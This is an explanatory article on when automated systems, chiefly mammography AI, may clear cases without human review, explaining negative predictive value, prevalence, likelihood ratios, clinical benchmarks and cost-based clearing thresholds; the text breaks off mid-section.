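# Letting automated systems rule out cases without human review: negative predictive value and error costs

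## What it means for a system to clear a case

Automated systems sort cases in many fields where nearly every case turns out to be harmless, such as mammogram screening, card payments, and pretrial document searches. A system *clears* a case when it closes the case as negative without human review. For example, a mammogram is reported as normal or a payment goes through. A person reviews the remaining cases, as they would have without the system.

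Most of the evidence on clearing comes from medical screening, where the number of normal cases is very large. The United States alone produces about 40 million mammograms a year (Fan, Thompson and colleagues, 2025, *Use of Expected Utility to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices*). More than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026, *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*), so radiologists spend most of their screening time on normal images. Software that cleared even half of those images would free a great deal of scarce radiologist time, but it would eventually also clear a woman with cancer whose mammogram nobody had looked at. The dispute is over when the time saved justifies the risk of missing cancers.

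### Sorting, marking and second reading

Clearing is easy to confuse with three other uses of the same kind of software, but in those a person still looks at every case.

Some software sorts a worklist by urgency, analysing scans as they arrive and alerting a clinician to any that suggest a time-critical condition, such as a stroke. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, specified in its order *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage* (2020) that such a device "does not remove cases from a reading queue". The main harm the FDA foresaw was delay, either because the software fails to flag an urgent scan or because its alerts push other patients back. Thompson, Levine and colleagues modelled the effect on waiting times in *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms* (2024).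 In their model, radiologists read the flagged images first and then all the others. A patient whose bleed the software misses therefore waits longer than she would have without it, but a radiologist still reads her scan.

Other software marks findings on an image for a radiologist who is reading it anyway. In an order in the Federal Register (2020), the FDA described this type as "not intended to replace the review by a qualified radiologist" and excluded its use for triage. A missing mark may mislead the radiologist, but she can still see the whole image.

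In the third arrangement, software replaces one of two radiologists. This applies mainly in Europe, where many screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. The review *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial that studied this by putting an AI system into the reading workflow for 55,000 women. A variant keeps two radiologists for suspicious images and assigns one to the rest. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging*, a narrative review, summarises a study by Balta and colleagues in which examinations that scored 1 to 7 on a ten-point scale received one human reading instead of two. Reading work fell by 32.6%, with no loss of the cancers that screening had detected. This result supports reducing two readers to one, but it is much weaker evidence for removing the only reader, because the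 remaining radiologist could still recall a woman whom the software had scored low.

Software that labels an image "normal" has not cleared the case if a radiologist reads the image afterwards. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that in the German PRAIM study, software tagged 56.7% of 461,818 examinations as normal. Radiologists could still disagree, and in the group that used the software, they found 20 cancers among the tagged examinations.

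The word "triage" can be confusing. The FDA uses it to mean putting cases in order, but Vara, a Berlin company with European certification for a system that clears mammograms, calls its product "Autonomous Triage". Clearing was rare among the authorised US products reviewed in *The clinician-AI interface* (McNamara, Yi and Lotter, 2024). Of the 104 image-reading products counted up to October 2023, 59% sorted cases by urgency. Only one application, the detection of diabetic eye disease, involved software that interpreted images without a clinician. The paper also cites an FDA letter reminding doctors that sorting software for blocked brain arteries cannot rule out a blockage. A doctor who reads the absence of an alert as an all-clear is using a sorting tool to clear cases, without any of the testing that clearing would need.

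### The arithmetic of a cleared case

Take an invented system that examines 100,000 cases, of which 700 have the condition it looks for. The system clears some cases and sends the others to a person:

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cleared | 35 (misses) | 64,545 (true negatives) | 64,580 |
| Sent to a person | 665 (true positives) | 34,755 (false alarms) | 35,420 |
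| Total | 700 | 99,300 | 100,000 |

A *miss*, or false negative, is a cleared case that has the condition. A *false alarm*, or false positive, is a case that the system treats as positive although the condition is absent. The standard measures are all ratios of the numbers in this table:

- *Prevalence* is the share of all cases that have the condition: 700 of 100,000, or 0.7%.
- *Sensitivity* is the share of cases with the condition that the system calls positive: 665 of 700, or 95%.
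- *Specificity* is the share of cases without the condition that the system calls negative: 64,545 of 99,300, or 65%.
- The *cleared share* is the fraction of all cases that the system clears: 64,580 of 100,000, or about 65%.
- *Negative predictive value* (NPV) is the share of cleared cases that truly are negative: 64,545 of 64,580, or 99.95%.

The remaining 0.05% is the *miss rate among cleared cases*, or one miss per 1,845 cases cleared. Sensitivity is the chance that the system sends a woman with cancer on to a radiologist, while NPV is the chance that a woman whose mammogram it has cleared does not have cancer.

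NPV follows from sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. Suppose the system examines N cases. Of these, N × prevalence have the condition, and the system wrongly clears a fraction (1 − sensitivity) of them. Another N × (1 − prevalence) do not have it, and the system rightly clears a fraction of them equal to its specificity. Dividing the rightly cleared cases by all cleared cases, and cancelling N, gives:

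NPV = specificity × (1 − prevalence) / [specificity × (1 − prevalence) + (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence]

With the numbers above, this is 0.64545 / (0.64545 + 0.00035), or 99.95%. The expression in square brackets is the cleared share.

Prevalence matters as much in this formula as the quality of the system does. The same system, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged, gives these results on 100,000 cases from different populations:

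| Prevalence | Cases cleared | Misses | NPV | Cleared cases per miss | NPV if cases were cleared at random |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.7% | 64,580 | 35 | 99.95% | 1,845 | 99.3% |
| 5% | 62,000 | 250 | 99.6% | 248 | 95% |
| 20% | 53,000 | 1,000 | 98.1% | 53 | 80% |

Both ends of this range occur in practice. Cancer prevalence was 0.76% in the mammograms that Bernstein and colleagues studied. For chest X-rays, the review *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* gives a range of 1% to 20% for abnormal findings. Large percentages like those in the last column of the table can mislead. Where only 0.7% of cases have the condition, software that cleared cases at random would still be right in about 99.3% of the cases it cleared.

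Fan and colleagues write the formula so that the effect of the system is separate from that of the population. They use the negative likelihood ratio, (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, which here is 0.05 / 0.65, or one thirteenth. When this system clears a case, the odds that the case has the condition fall to a thirteenth of what they were. That reduction is the same in every row of the table, so the remaining odds depend on the starting odds. In practice the reduction can vary, because sensitivity and specificity can change when the mix of patients or the equipment changes.

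An NPV from a study means little without the study's prevalence. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* (Rodriguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues, 2019), an early test of clearing, used 2,652 examinations, of which 653 showed cancer. Researchers often enrich samples this way because the samples would otherwise contain too few cancers to analyse. Such a sample can show what share of cancers a system would clear, but an NPV computed where a quarter of the cases have cancer does not apply to a programme where fewer than one in a hundred do.

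Sensitivity and specificity also depend on where someone sets the *clearing threshold*. Most systems give each case a score and clear the cases that score below this threshold. Raising it saves more work but causes more misses. In the 2019 study, one threshold cut the reading work by 17% and excluded 1% of the examinations with cancer, while a higher one cut the work by 47% and excluded 7%.

Bernstein and colleagues measured the same trade-off on 114,229 screening mammograms from one US centre. They used Mirai, an openly available model that estimates the risk of cancer within a year. With a threshold of 0.05, clearing would have removed 36% of the mammograms from the radiologists' work, with 49 cancers among them, or one per 839 cleared. With a threshold of 0.20, it would have removed 75%, with 223 cancers, or one per 382. They offer these thresholds as illustrations, not recommendations.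 The invented system is optimistic compared with Mirai. At almost the same sensitivity, about 94%, it clears 65% of cases, while Mirai cleared 36%.

### Why the two errors cost differently

The invented system makes 34,755 false alarms and 35 misses, nearly a thousand to one. The imbalance makes sense because the two errors have different consequences. Each false alarm goes to a radiologist, who reads the case as she would have without the software and can dismiss it, so the software only fails to save her a few minutes of work. After a miss, the woman receives a normal result, and nobody looks again until she has symptoms or her next screening is due. If her cancer is found before that screening, doctors call it an *interval cancer*.

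Misses are also hard to notice when they happen. A radiologist who keeps dismissing the software's false alarms soon learns how common they are, but Fan and colleagues note that people whom a screening programme does not recall usually have no follow-up examination to show whether they had cancer.

A system's false alarm becomes expensive when the radiologist makes the same mistake and recalls a healthy woman for more tests. Pedemonte, Tsue and colleagues (2024), in *A Semiautonomous Deep Learning System to Reduce False Positives in Screening Mammography*, cite estimates that more than half of those who undergo ten screening examinations will have at least one such recall and over 20% will have an unnecessary biopsy, at a national cost of about $2.8 billion a year. Clearing mammograms automatically can prevent some of these recalls because radiologists never read the cleared mammograms. Of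 the mammograms that Mirai would have cleared at the 0.20 threshold, radiologists had recalled 5,803 without cancer and 141 of the 223 with cancer. Clearing at that threshold would have avoided 41 recalls of healthy women for each cancer missed that radiologists had caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a miss is than a needless recall.

Radiologists had also missed the other 82 cancers, so clearing those cases would have lost nothing that the existing service had found. But clearing cannot add a detection by itself. Fan and colleagues observe that when researchers simulate clearing on past readings, sensitivity can only stay level or fall, while specificity can only stay level or rise. Any gain in detection has to come from radiologists doing better on the remaining cases. They might, since there are fewer cases to read and a larger share of them have cancer (1.9%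 instead of 0.7% in the invented example). Bernstein and colleagues treat the size of this improvement as unknown and test scenarios in which radiologists find from 10% to 70% of the cancers they had missed among the remaining cases.

### Four views on when clearing is justified

On one view, a system may clear cases if its NPV exceeds a level fixed in advance, such as 99.9%, and the same level can apply to every system that does the same job.

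A second view is that a system should clear a case only when the expected harm of a miss is smaller than the cost of human review. The minimum acceptable NPV therefore depends on the condition and the cost of review.

A third view is that clearing should be judged by whether the service as a whole does better or worse with it than without it, since people miss cases too. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reported a result of this kind in *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays*, in which a commercial tool had critical misses at a rate equal to or lower than that of radiologists.

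The fourth view is that a person should look at every case. The RSNA has taken this position for now. It and the American College of Radiology asked the FDA to hold off on rules for autonomous software, including software that identifies normal examinations, because they judged that the software was not close to safe enough, as Ridley reported in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*.

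Some of the disagreement is about values, chiefly how many needless recalls or hours of reading one missed cancer outweighs. Much of it is about facts. Experts have to agree on what counts as a miss, which is hard when radiologists disagree about whether an X-ray is abnormal. Someone also has to establish how often a human reader would have caught the abnormal cases that a system clears. If the answer is almost never, requiring a person to look at every case adds little safety, but if it is usually, removing the reader can mean a real loss of safety even when the NPV is high. Measuring an error rate of one in 1,845 cleared cases before deployment takes a very large study, and afterwards the rate may double without anyone noticing. The answers may also differ outside medicine, where a wrongly cleared payment or document does other kinds of harm and may be discovered sooner, or never.

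## First view: a high enough negative predictive value is sufficient

After software clears her mammogram, a woman may ask how likely she is to have cancer anyway. The average probability can be calculated from NPV but not from sensitivity alone, which describes only women who have cancer, and she does not know whether she is one of them. People who think a high enough NPV justifies clearing cases start from this point. They also argue that a regulator or professional society can set the required NPV in advance, so that a developer cannot choose a flattering measure after seeing the results.

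They can also point out that doctors already stop investigating some patients after a negative result from a test with a high enough NPV. The benchmarks for small bowel polyps, heart attacks and lung clots show where the required numbers come from. None of these examples is clearing in the full sense, because a doctor applies the rule in each case, but a negative result still means that nobody carries out the more thorough examination that would otherwise follow.

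### Leaving small polyps in place

Doctors performing a colonoscopy find many polyps of 5 mm or less. Some are adenomas, which can develop into cancer, and others are harmless. Doctors usually remove them all and send them to a pathologist. The American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ASGE) wanted to let doctors judge a polyp during the examination, using special imaging, and leave it alone if it looked harmless. Its benchmark for polyps in the rectum and sigmoid colon, the last part of the bowel, is a negative predictive value (NPV) of at least 90% for adenomas when the doctor is highly confident.

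An ASGE committee set the 90% threshold before the society reviewed whether any technology met it. The *ASGE Technology Committee systematic review and meta-analysis assessing the ASGE PIVI thresholds* (2015) explains why such a rule would be useful. Removing harmless polyps costs money and occasionally injures patients, and polyps this small very rarely contain cancer. The review estimates that judging small polyps by eye could save the United States more than $1 billion a year. These are good reasons to have a benchmark, but not to choose 90% over 85% or 95%.

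An NPV of 90% means that one in ten of the polyps left behind is an adenoma. That is tolerable only because missing an adenoma this small rarely causes harm. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's *Definition of competence standards for optical diagnosis of diminutive colorectal polyps* puts the risk of cancer in a polyp of this size at roughly 1 in 3,000, and cites a Japanese series in which none of 508 untreated small adenomas became advanced during follow-up.

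The ASGE committee pooled 19 studies of narrow-band imaging and found an NPV of 91%, just above the benchmark. Experts reached 93% and novices 87%. But the share of polyps that were adenomas ranged from 18% to 88% across the studies, and NPV depends heavily on that share.

A simulation in the European statement shows that the same diagnostic accuracy can meet the American benchmark in one group of patients and miss it in another. It assumed that doctors correctly identified 90% of adenomas and 80% of harmless hyperplastic polyps. In people who had gone straight to colonoscopy for screening, doctors would leave 350 polyps in place per 1,000 patients, of which 26 would be neoplastic (abnormal growths, mostly adenomas), for an NPV of 93%. In people who had a colonoscopy because a stool test had found blood, they would leave 219 per 1,000 patients, of which 37 would be neoplastic, for an NPV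 of 83%.

The European society chose a different kind of standard, 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. It said the American criteria were impractical for daily use, and the change also removes most of the dependence on prevalence. The numbers again came from expert judgement, with 21 of 22 panel members agreeing in a vote after they reviewed simulated consequences for a range of accuracies.

### Sending chest pain patients home

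Emergency departments see many patients with chest pain, few of whom are having a heart attack. Doctors measure troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, and can send patients with very low levels home early. To do this, they need to decide how many later heart attacks and cardiac deaths among those patients they will accept.

Than, Herbert and colleagues (2013) surveyed clinicians about the risk they would accept in *What is an acceptable risk of major adverse cardiac event*. *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*, a Dutch survey of family doctors, reports that most emergency physicians accept a miss rate below 1%, or an NPV above 99%. This threshold is therefore based on what doctors say they would accept. Doctors can also be stricter, as *Most Clinicians Are Still Not Comfortable Sending Chest Pain Patients Home* (Weinstock, Pallaci and colleagues,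 2021) found that many remained reluctant to discharge patients even at very low risk.

The miss rate doctors say they would accept can also be lower than the rate in practice. The Dutch family doctors wanted to miss between 0.1% and 1% of acute heart problems, but earlier studies had found miss rates of 0.7% to 2% during regular office hours, and one cohort of 298 patients had a rate of 8.2%. Samuels, Cocchiarale and colleagues (2022), in *What is the acceptable miss rate for a major adverse cardiac event*, asked the same question at a 2021 conference and warned that a very low target leads to unnecessary admissions, in which patients pick up infections, fall, or undergo procedures they did not need.

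Troponin testing meets the 1% benchmark easily. *High-Sensitivity Troponin and the Application of Risk Stratification Thresholds* followed 32,837 patients whose first troponin result was within the normal range. Of the 23,260 with a level below 5 nanograms per litre, 55 had a heart attack or died of a cardiac cause within 30 days, for an NPV of 99.8%. The whole group had 517 such events, however, so the cut-off identified 89% of them and missed 11%. (Patients with clearly raised troponin were not in this group, so the test's sensitivity among all chest pain patients would be higher.)

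These figures also weaken the argument that NPV gives a patient the information she wants. About 1 in 850 patients below 2 nanograms per litre had an event, compared with about 1 in 260 of those between 2 and 5. The same NPV of 99.8% covers both groups, although the risk was about three times as high in the second. The NPV of software that clears every mammogram below some score is also an average, so a woman just under the threshold is probably at higher risk than it suggests.

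### Excluding a clot in the lung

The margin for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung arteries, is better founded because it comes from the performance of the reference test. Traditionally that test was pulmonary angiography, in which doctors inject dye into these arteries and take X-rays. *Simplified reliable diagnostic management of acute pulmonary embolism* reports that 1.7% of patients with a normal angiogram still had a clot within three months, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.0% to 2.7%. Doctors who accept that failure rate after the most thorough examination available can reasonably accept it after a simpler one.

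The simpler examination combines a clinical score with D-dimer, a blood test for fragments of dissolving clots. Patients with a low score and a low D-dimer do not need a CT scan. *Variable D-dimer thresholds for suspected pulmonary embolism* compared the standard D-dimer cut-off with a looser one that varied with the patient's estimated risk. The standard rule spared 26% of patients a scan, and 0.88% of those later had a clot (confidence interval 0.29% to 2.1%). The looser rule spared 36%, but 2.1% of those later had a clot (1.2% to 3.4%). If the upper confidence limit must stay below 2.7%, the standard rule passes and the looser one fails. Supporters of a benchmark fixed in advance want it to prevent this kind of change, which saves work but slowly erodes safety.

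However, the margin has become easier to meet because CT scanners made it easy to test for clots, and doctors began testing people who were less likely to have one. Righini and Robert-Ebadi (2018), in *Diagnosis of pulmonary embolism*, note that current studies therefore try to exclude the disease in populations where it is fairly rare. If only 2% of patients had a clot, a hospital could send them all home untested and the failure rate would still be below 2.7%.

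Dronkers, van Der Hulle and colleagues (2017) responded to this problem in *Towards a tailored diagnostic standard for future diagnostic studies in pulmonary embolism*, written on behalf of a committee of the International Society on Thrombosis and Haemostasis. They proposed replacing the single margin with one that depends on prevalence.

### The coin-toss objection

The problem is worse in breast screening, where cancer is much rarer. In the invented example, a clinic that cleared mammograms by tossing a coin would miss 350 of the 700 cancers, yet its NPV would be 99.3%, above the benchmarks for polyps and heart attacks.

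A clinic that closed every case unread would also have an NPV of 99.3%. A defender of NPV could reply that the remaining 0.7% risk is low however the clinic arrived at it. But a health service that runs a screening programme has already decided that a 0.7% risk is worth investigating, so any sensible benchmark has to be higher than 99.3%.

A benchmark of 99.9% would exclude the coin, but useful and poor systems would still differ only in the decimals. Iris Chen, Hannah Milch and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, published an example in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* in September 2025. They ran a commercial AI system on 26,693 standard digital mammograms and 4,824 tomosynthesis examinations, which image the breast in layers, according to Imaging Technology News' *AI Helps Achieve Higher Negative Predictive Value, Recall Rates* (2025). They used a state cancer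 registry to identify which women were diagnosed with breast cancer within a year.

The software rated each examination as low, intermediate or elevated risk. When the researchers counted only elevated risk as positive, the software's NPV on the standard mammograms was 99.8%, compared with 99.9% for the radiologists who had originally read them. AuntMinnie's *AI interpretation leads to high NPV, recall rates in breast imaging* called this NPV "near-perfect", but the software's sensitivity was 74.4%, compared with 88.6% for the radiologists.

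The published rates imply that about 0.6% of the examinations involved cancer, or 60 in every 10,000. Of those 10,000, the software would classify about 8,600 as negative and miss 15 cancers, while the radiologists would classify about 9,280 as negative and miss 7. Classifying examinations by coin flip would give an NPV of 99.4%, only about half a percentage point below the radiologists' NPV. The software's NPV is only about 0.1 percentage points below the radiologists', but it would miss about twice as many cancers.

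The comparison probably favors the radiologists slightly, because their own recalls led to many of the diagnoses in the registry. A slow-growing cancer that only the software flagged might not have been diagnosed within a year. Correcting for this could narrow the gap in sensitivity, but it would not make NPV any better at showing the gap.

When intermediate risk also counted as positive, sensitivity rose sharply, to 94.0% on the standard mammograms and, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2025), to 89.2% on tomosynthesis. The software then classified 41.8% of the standard mammograms as positive. That rate would be far too high for recalling women, but if the software were only clearing cases, it would mean that radiologists still had to read those mammograms. The team concluded that AI could safely sort out negative examinations. Its data support that conclusion much better at this threshold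 than at the higher one, although the NPVs are almost the same.

### Repairing the benchmark

The easiest fix is to compare the miss rate among cleared cases with the prevalence before testing. In the invented example, 0.7% of all cases have cancer and 0.054% of cleared cases do, so the cases this system clears have about a thirteenth of the average risk. For the coin, both rates are 0.7%.

Fan and colleagues' negative likelihood ratio, (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, makes the same comparison using odds. The smaller the ratio, the more a negative result lowers the odds of cancer. The invented system's ratio is about 0.08. A coin flip clears half of the cancers and half of the normal cases, so its ratio is 1 at any prevalence. Clearing every case also gives a ratio of 1.

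Calculating the ratio for the tests in this section changes their order considerably:

| Test | Prevalence | Sensitivity | NPV | Negative likelihood ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Invented system | 0.7% | 95% | 99.95% | 0.08 |
| Mammography AI, intermediate risk counted as positive | about 0.6% | 94% | 99.9% | 0.10 |
| Radiologists reading the same mammograms | about 0.6% | 89% | 99.9% | 0.12 |
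| Troponin below 5 ng/L, events within 30 days | 1.6% | 89% | 99.8% | 0.15 |
| Polyp AI, Danish study | 63% | 93% | 74% | 0.21 |
| Mammography AI, only elevated risk counted as positive | about 0.6% | 74% | 99.8% | 0.30 |

The polyp software has by far the lowest NPV in the table, but a negative result from it lowers the odds more than a negative result from the mammography software at its higher threshold. *Diagnostic performance of real-time characterization in artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* (Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the polyp software, a commercial product called GI Genius, at four Danish centres. The software judged 184 small polyps in the rectum and sigmoid colon and called 31 harmless, but 8 of those were adenomas. Its NPV was therefore 74%, far short of the ASGE benchmark.

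Lagström and colleagues also cite an earlier study of GI Genius on 295 small polyps, which found an NPV of 97.6%, a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 93.2%. The NPV was much lower in the Danish study, but the likelihood ratio was almost the same as the earlier study's 0.19. If the three earlier figures describe the same polyps, only about 11% of those polyps were adenomas, compared with 63% in Denmark, and that difference is enough to explain nearly all of the fall in NPV. Specificity was also worse in the Danish study, at only 33%, so the software would have spared few patients a needless removal.

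The likelihood ratio also shows how much a fixed NPV demands in different populations. To reach a required NPV, a test needs a ratio no higher than:

[(1 − NPV) / NPV] × [(1 − prevalence) / prevalence]

A test can reach an NPV of 90% by halving the odds of an adenoma if 18% of polyps are adenomas, the lowest share in the ASGE review, but it has to cut the odds to about a sixty-sixth if 88% are. For lung clots, a failure rate of 1.7% requires a negative result to cut the odds to 0.07 times their starting value if 20% of patients have a clot, but only to 0.33 times if 5% do. Tying the allowed failure rate to prevalence, as Dronkers and colleagues proposed, keeps a weak test from passing because doctors have started testing healthier people.

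This repair gives up part of what made NPV attractive. A patient sent home with a 1% chance of a clot faces the same danger whether the disease was common or rare among the other people tested that year, but a margin that moves with prevalence makes her acceptable risk depend on how common it was. The likelihood ratio has the opposite weakness to NPV, because it measures what the test contributes but not how much risk remains. A ratio of 0.08 leaves about 1 cancer in 1,800 cleared mammograms, but where 63% of polyps are adenomas, it would leave 1 adenoma in about every 9 cleared polyps. A benchmark could exclude both a coin flip and a good test used on the wrong population by setting a maximum remaining risk and a maximum likelihood ratio.

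Reporting sensitivity beside NPV is simpler still, and some medical researchers already do it. *Clinical History and Detectable Troponin Concentrations below the 99th Percentile* followed 4,476 patients with chest pain and a normal first troponin. Undetectable troponin had an NPV of 99.1% for death or a heart attack within a year, which the paper calls "optimal", and a sensitivity of 90.2%, which it calls "suboptimal". Both descriptions are fair. The NPV matters most to the patient, because it shows that someone with undetectable troponin was at low risk. Whoever is responsible for the whole service has more reason to look at the sensitivity, because a hospital that relied on this result alone would have sent home about one in ten of the people who went on to have a heart attack or die.

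None of these repairs determines how high the required NPV should be. Both benchmarks come from experienced doctors, but the polyp benchmark allows one miss in ten cleared cases and the heart attack benchmark fewer than one in a hundred. They differ because a small adenoma will probably still be small at the next colonoscopy, while a missed heart attack can kill within days. NPV, sensitivity and the likelihood ratio measure only how often errors occur, so whoever sets the benchmark has to judge separately how bad each error is.

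## Second view: the costs of misses and reviews should set the threshold

People who hold the second view think a screening programme should judge harms before it sets a benchmark. The programme would first decide how bad a missed cancer is compared with a needless recall, and what a radiologist's reading costs. It can then use these values to calculate the clearing threshold, the probability of cancer below which a reading costs more than it is worth.

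### Origins of the idea

The reasoning began with Chow (1957), who studied in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* when a machine that reads print should guess at a smudged character and when it should reject the character and leave it for a person to read. He gave each consequence a weight in advance and derived the policy with the lowest expected cost. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a modern version as a theorem, in which a case is rejected when the expected loss from deciding it is at least as large as the cost of rejecting it.

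Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejection costs 0.2. A machine that answers yes or no should then answer "no" when the probability of "yes" is below 0.2, answer "yes" when it is above 0.8, and reject everything in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that this rule requires only the range the probability falls in, not its exact value.

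Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, then worked out how errors fall as rejections rise. Suppose a machine rejects every character with more than a 20% chance of error. If the rule is made slightly stricter, the next 100 characters it rejects each have about a 20% chance of error, so rejecting them prevents about 20 errors. The early rejections prevent the most errors, and *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes the diminishing returns from later ones.

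Chow's rule gives every rejection the same cost, as if the person who takes over were always right. Medical tests can be wrong, and in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds on the probability of disease that account for this. Below the "testing threshold", a doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the "test-treatment threshold", the doctor should treat without testing. A test is worth doing only between the two, where its result could change what the doctor does. A radiologist's reading is also an imperfect test, so the testing threshold is the relevant one for clearing cases without human review.

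In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) argued that machine learning systems should choose the answer with the lowest expected cost, even when another answer is more probable. For example, a bank can reasonably refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Elkan also warned against measuring costs from different starting points. A well-known set of German loan data came with a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for refusing someone who would have defaulted. But a refusal has the same effect on the bank's cash in both cases, so the last two costs should be equal. The same mistake is easy to make with cancer. The harm of a miss is the additional harm from not finding the cancer now, and it excludes any harm the cancer would have done even if it were found now.

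Vickers and Elkin proposed a way to score a whole test in 2006, which they called decision curve analysis. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives their formula:

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w

The first product is the share of people who are true positives, and the second, before it is multiplied by w, is the share who are false alarms. The weight w converts false alarms into units of true positives. In an example from *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, missing a cancer is four times as bad as performing an unnecessary invasive procedure, so w is 1/4 and a patient should have the procedure if her risk is above 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. Vickers and Elkin plotted net benefit over a range of such thresholds and compared it with treating everyone and treating no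 one. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, trace the formula back to Peirce, who used it in 1884 to calculate the profit from predicting tornadoes.

### Deriving the clearing threshold

For a single mammogram, p is the probability that the woman has cancer. L is the harm of a miss, F is the harm of a false alarm, meaning a needless recall, and r is the cost of a radiologist's review, all in the same units. The radiologist catches a cancer with probability s and recalls a healthy woman with probability f.

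If the software clears the mammogram, the only expected cost is that of a missed cancer:

cost of clearing = pL

If a radiologist reads it, the programme pays for the reading. She may still miss the cancer, or she may recall a healthy woman:

cost of review = r + p(1 − s)L + (1 − p)fF

Clearing is better when its cost is lower. Subtracting p(1 − s)L from both sides gives:

psL < r + (1 − p)fF

On the left is the expected benefit of a reading, and on the right is what the reading costs, including the needless recalls it causes. Collecting the terms in p gives p(sL + fF) < r + fF, so the software should clear the case when:

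p < (r + fF) / (sL + fF)

This is Pauker and Kassirer's testing threshold. Böttcher and Felder write it in the same form, with the radiologist in place of the test. If the reviewer never makes a mistake, s is 1, f is 0, and the threshold reduces to r/L, as in Chow's rule.

Setting F = 1 makes one needless recall the unit of measurement. Suppose that a missed cancer is 162 times as bad as a needless recall (L = 162), that the radiologist catches 90% of cancers and recalls 6.5% of healthy women, and that a reading is 0.02 times as bad as a needless recall (this last number is only an assumption). The threshold is then 0.085 / 145.865, or about 1 in 1,700. If a missed cancer is half as bad (L = 81), the threshold is about 1 in 860.

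Most of the 0.085 comes from needless recalls, and only 0.02 comes from the radiologist's time. Even without counting the radiologist's time, the threshold would be about 1 in 2,200. Below that level, a reading does women more harm than good on average, because it is so much more likely to cause a needless recall than to find a cancer.

The risk threshold for clearing is much lower than the threshold for recall. With a ratio of 162, a woman should be recalled if her risk is above 1 in 163. A woman whose risk is 1 in 1,000 does not need to be recalled, but a radiologist should still look at her mammogram, because looking takes little effort and may change the estimate of her risk considerably.

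The values of s and f must be those for mammograms near the threshold, which may be unusual. Cancers that get low scores from the software may be hard to see on the image, so radiologists may miss more of them. If s is 0.5 instead of 0.9, the threshold rises to about 1 in 950. But radiologists may also recall fewer healthy women when the images look plainly normal. If f is 0.02 and s is 0.9, the threshold falls to about 1 in 3,600. The Mirai results give rough real values. Among the mammograms that Mirai would have cleared at its higher threshold, radiologists had caught 63% of the cancers (s) and recalled about 7% of the women without cancer (f), which would put the threshold at about 1 in 1,200. But these figures are averages over all the mammograms Mirai would have cleared, including the safest, and not just those near the threshold.

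The score also has to be a real probability. Developers often train software on samples with a much higher proportion of cancers than in screening, and its scores may be far too high as a result. Elkan proved a formula that corrects them if cancers and normal images each look the same in both populations. For example, if a quarter of the training images showed cancer, a score of 1% would mean a risk of only about 1 in 4,700 where prevalence is 0.7%. Other errors in the scores are harder to correct, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong.

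### The last case cleared

The threshold applies to each mammogram separately, so a group of cleared mammograms can have a high NPV even when some of them should have gone to a radiologist.

Suppose software clears 64,000 mammograms. In 60,000 of them the risk of cancer is 1 in 5,000, and in the other 4,000 it is 1 in 500. The first group contains 12 cancers and the second contains 8, so the NPV is 99.97% and the average risk is 1 in 3,200, well below the threshold of 1 in 1,700. But a radiologist should have read the 4,000, because their risk is above the threshold. She would have found about seven of the eight cancers. If missing one cancer is as bad as 162 needless recalls, finding those cancers would have justified nearly 1,200 needless recalls. Her reading would have caused about 260 and taken time equivalent to another 80.

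A fixed NPV requirement can also be too strict. The 60,000 safer mammograms have an NPV of 99.98%, so they would fail a 99.99% benchmark even though the cost of reading them would exceed the benefit.

The average is the right number when software gives only a yes or a no, because nobody can tell which cleared cases are riskier. If the software gives a score, whoever sets the clearing threshold can ask what clearing the next thousand mammograms would add. Chow answered the same question about rejected characters.

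### Where the ratio of 162 comes from

Abbey, Eckstein and Boone (2013), in *Estimating the Relative Utility of Screening Mammography*, inferred the ratio from radiologists' decisions. A radiologist who recalls women on slighter suspicion finds more cancers, but each extra cancer found brings more needless recalls than the one before. If she balances the two well, she stops where finding one more cancer would add exactly as many needless recalls as she thinks it is worth, so her stopping point shows her ratio.

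The data came from DMIST, a large American trial of digital mammography in which 0.59% of the women had cancer, or one woman with cancer for every 168 without. At the radiologists' threshold for recall, catching one more percentage point of the cancers would have meant recalling roughly one more percentage point of the healthy women. Since there were 168 times as many healthy women, finding each additional cancer would have required about 160 to 170 needless recalls. Abbey and colleagues preferred an estimate of 162, with a statistical error of 14%.

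The choice of method matters more than that error. Their estimates ranged from 66 to 227, depending on the rating scale, the length of follow-up and the statistical model. They argued for the conditions that gave 162 and noted that this figure broadly agreed with earlier estimates made in other ways.

### What the method found in two simulations

Fan and colleagues, most of whom work at the FDA, used the ratio to judge two earlier studies that simulated clearing on past readings. In such a simulation, the software can cancel a radiologist's recall but never add one, so sensitivity cannot rise and specificity cannot fall. Almost any system will therefore show lower sensitivity and higher specificity, however good or bad it is.

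Expected utility combines the two into one number by subtracting a weighted false alarm rate from sensitivity:

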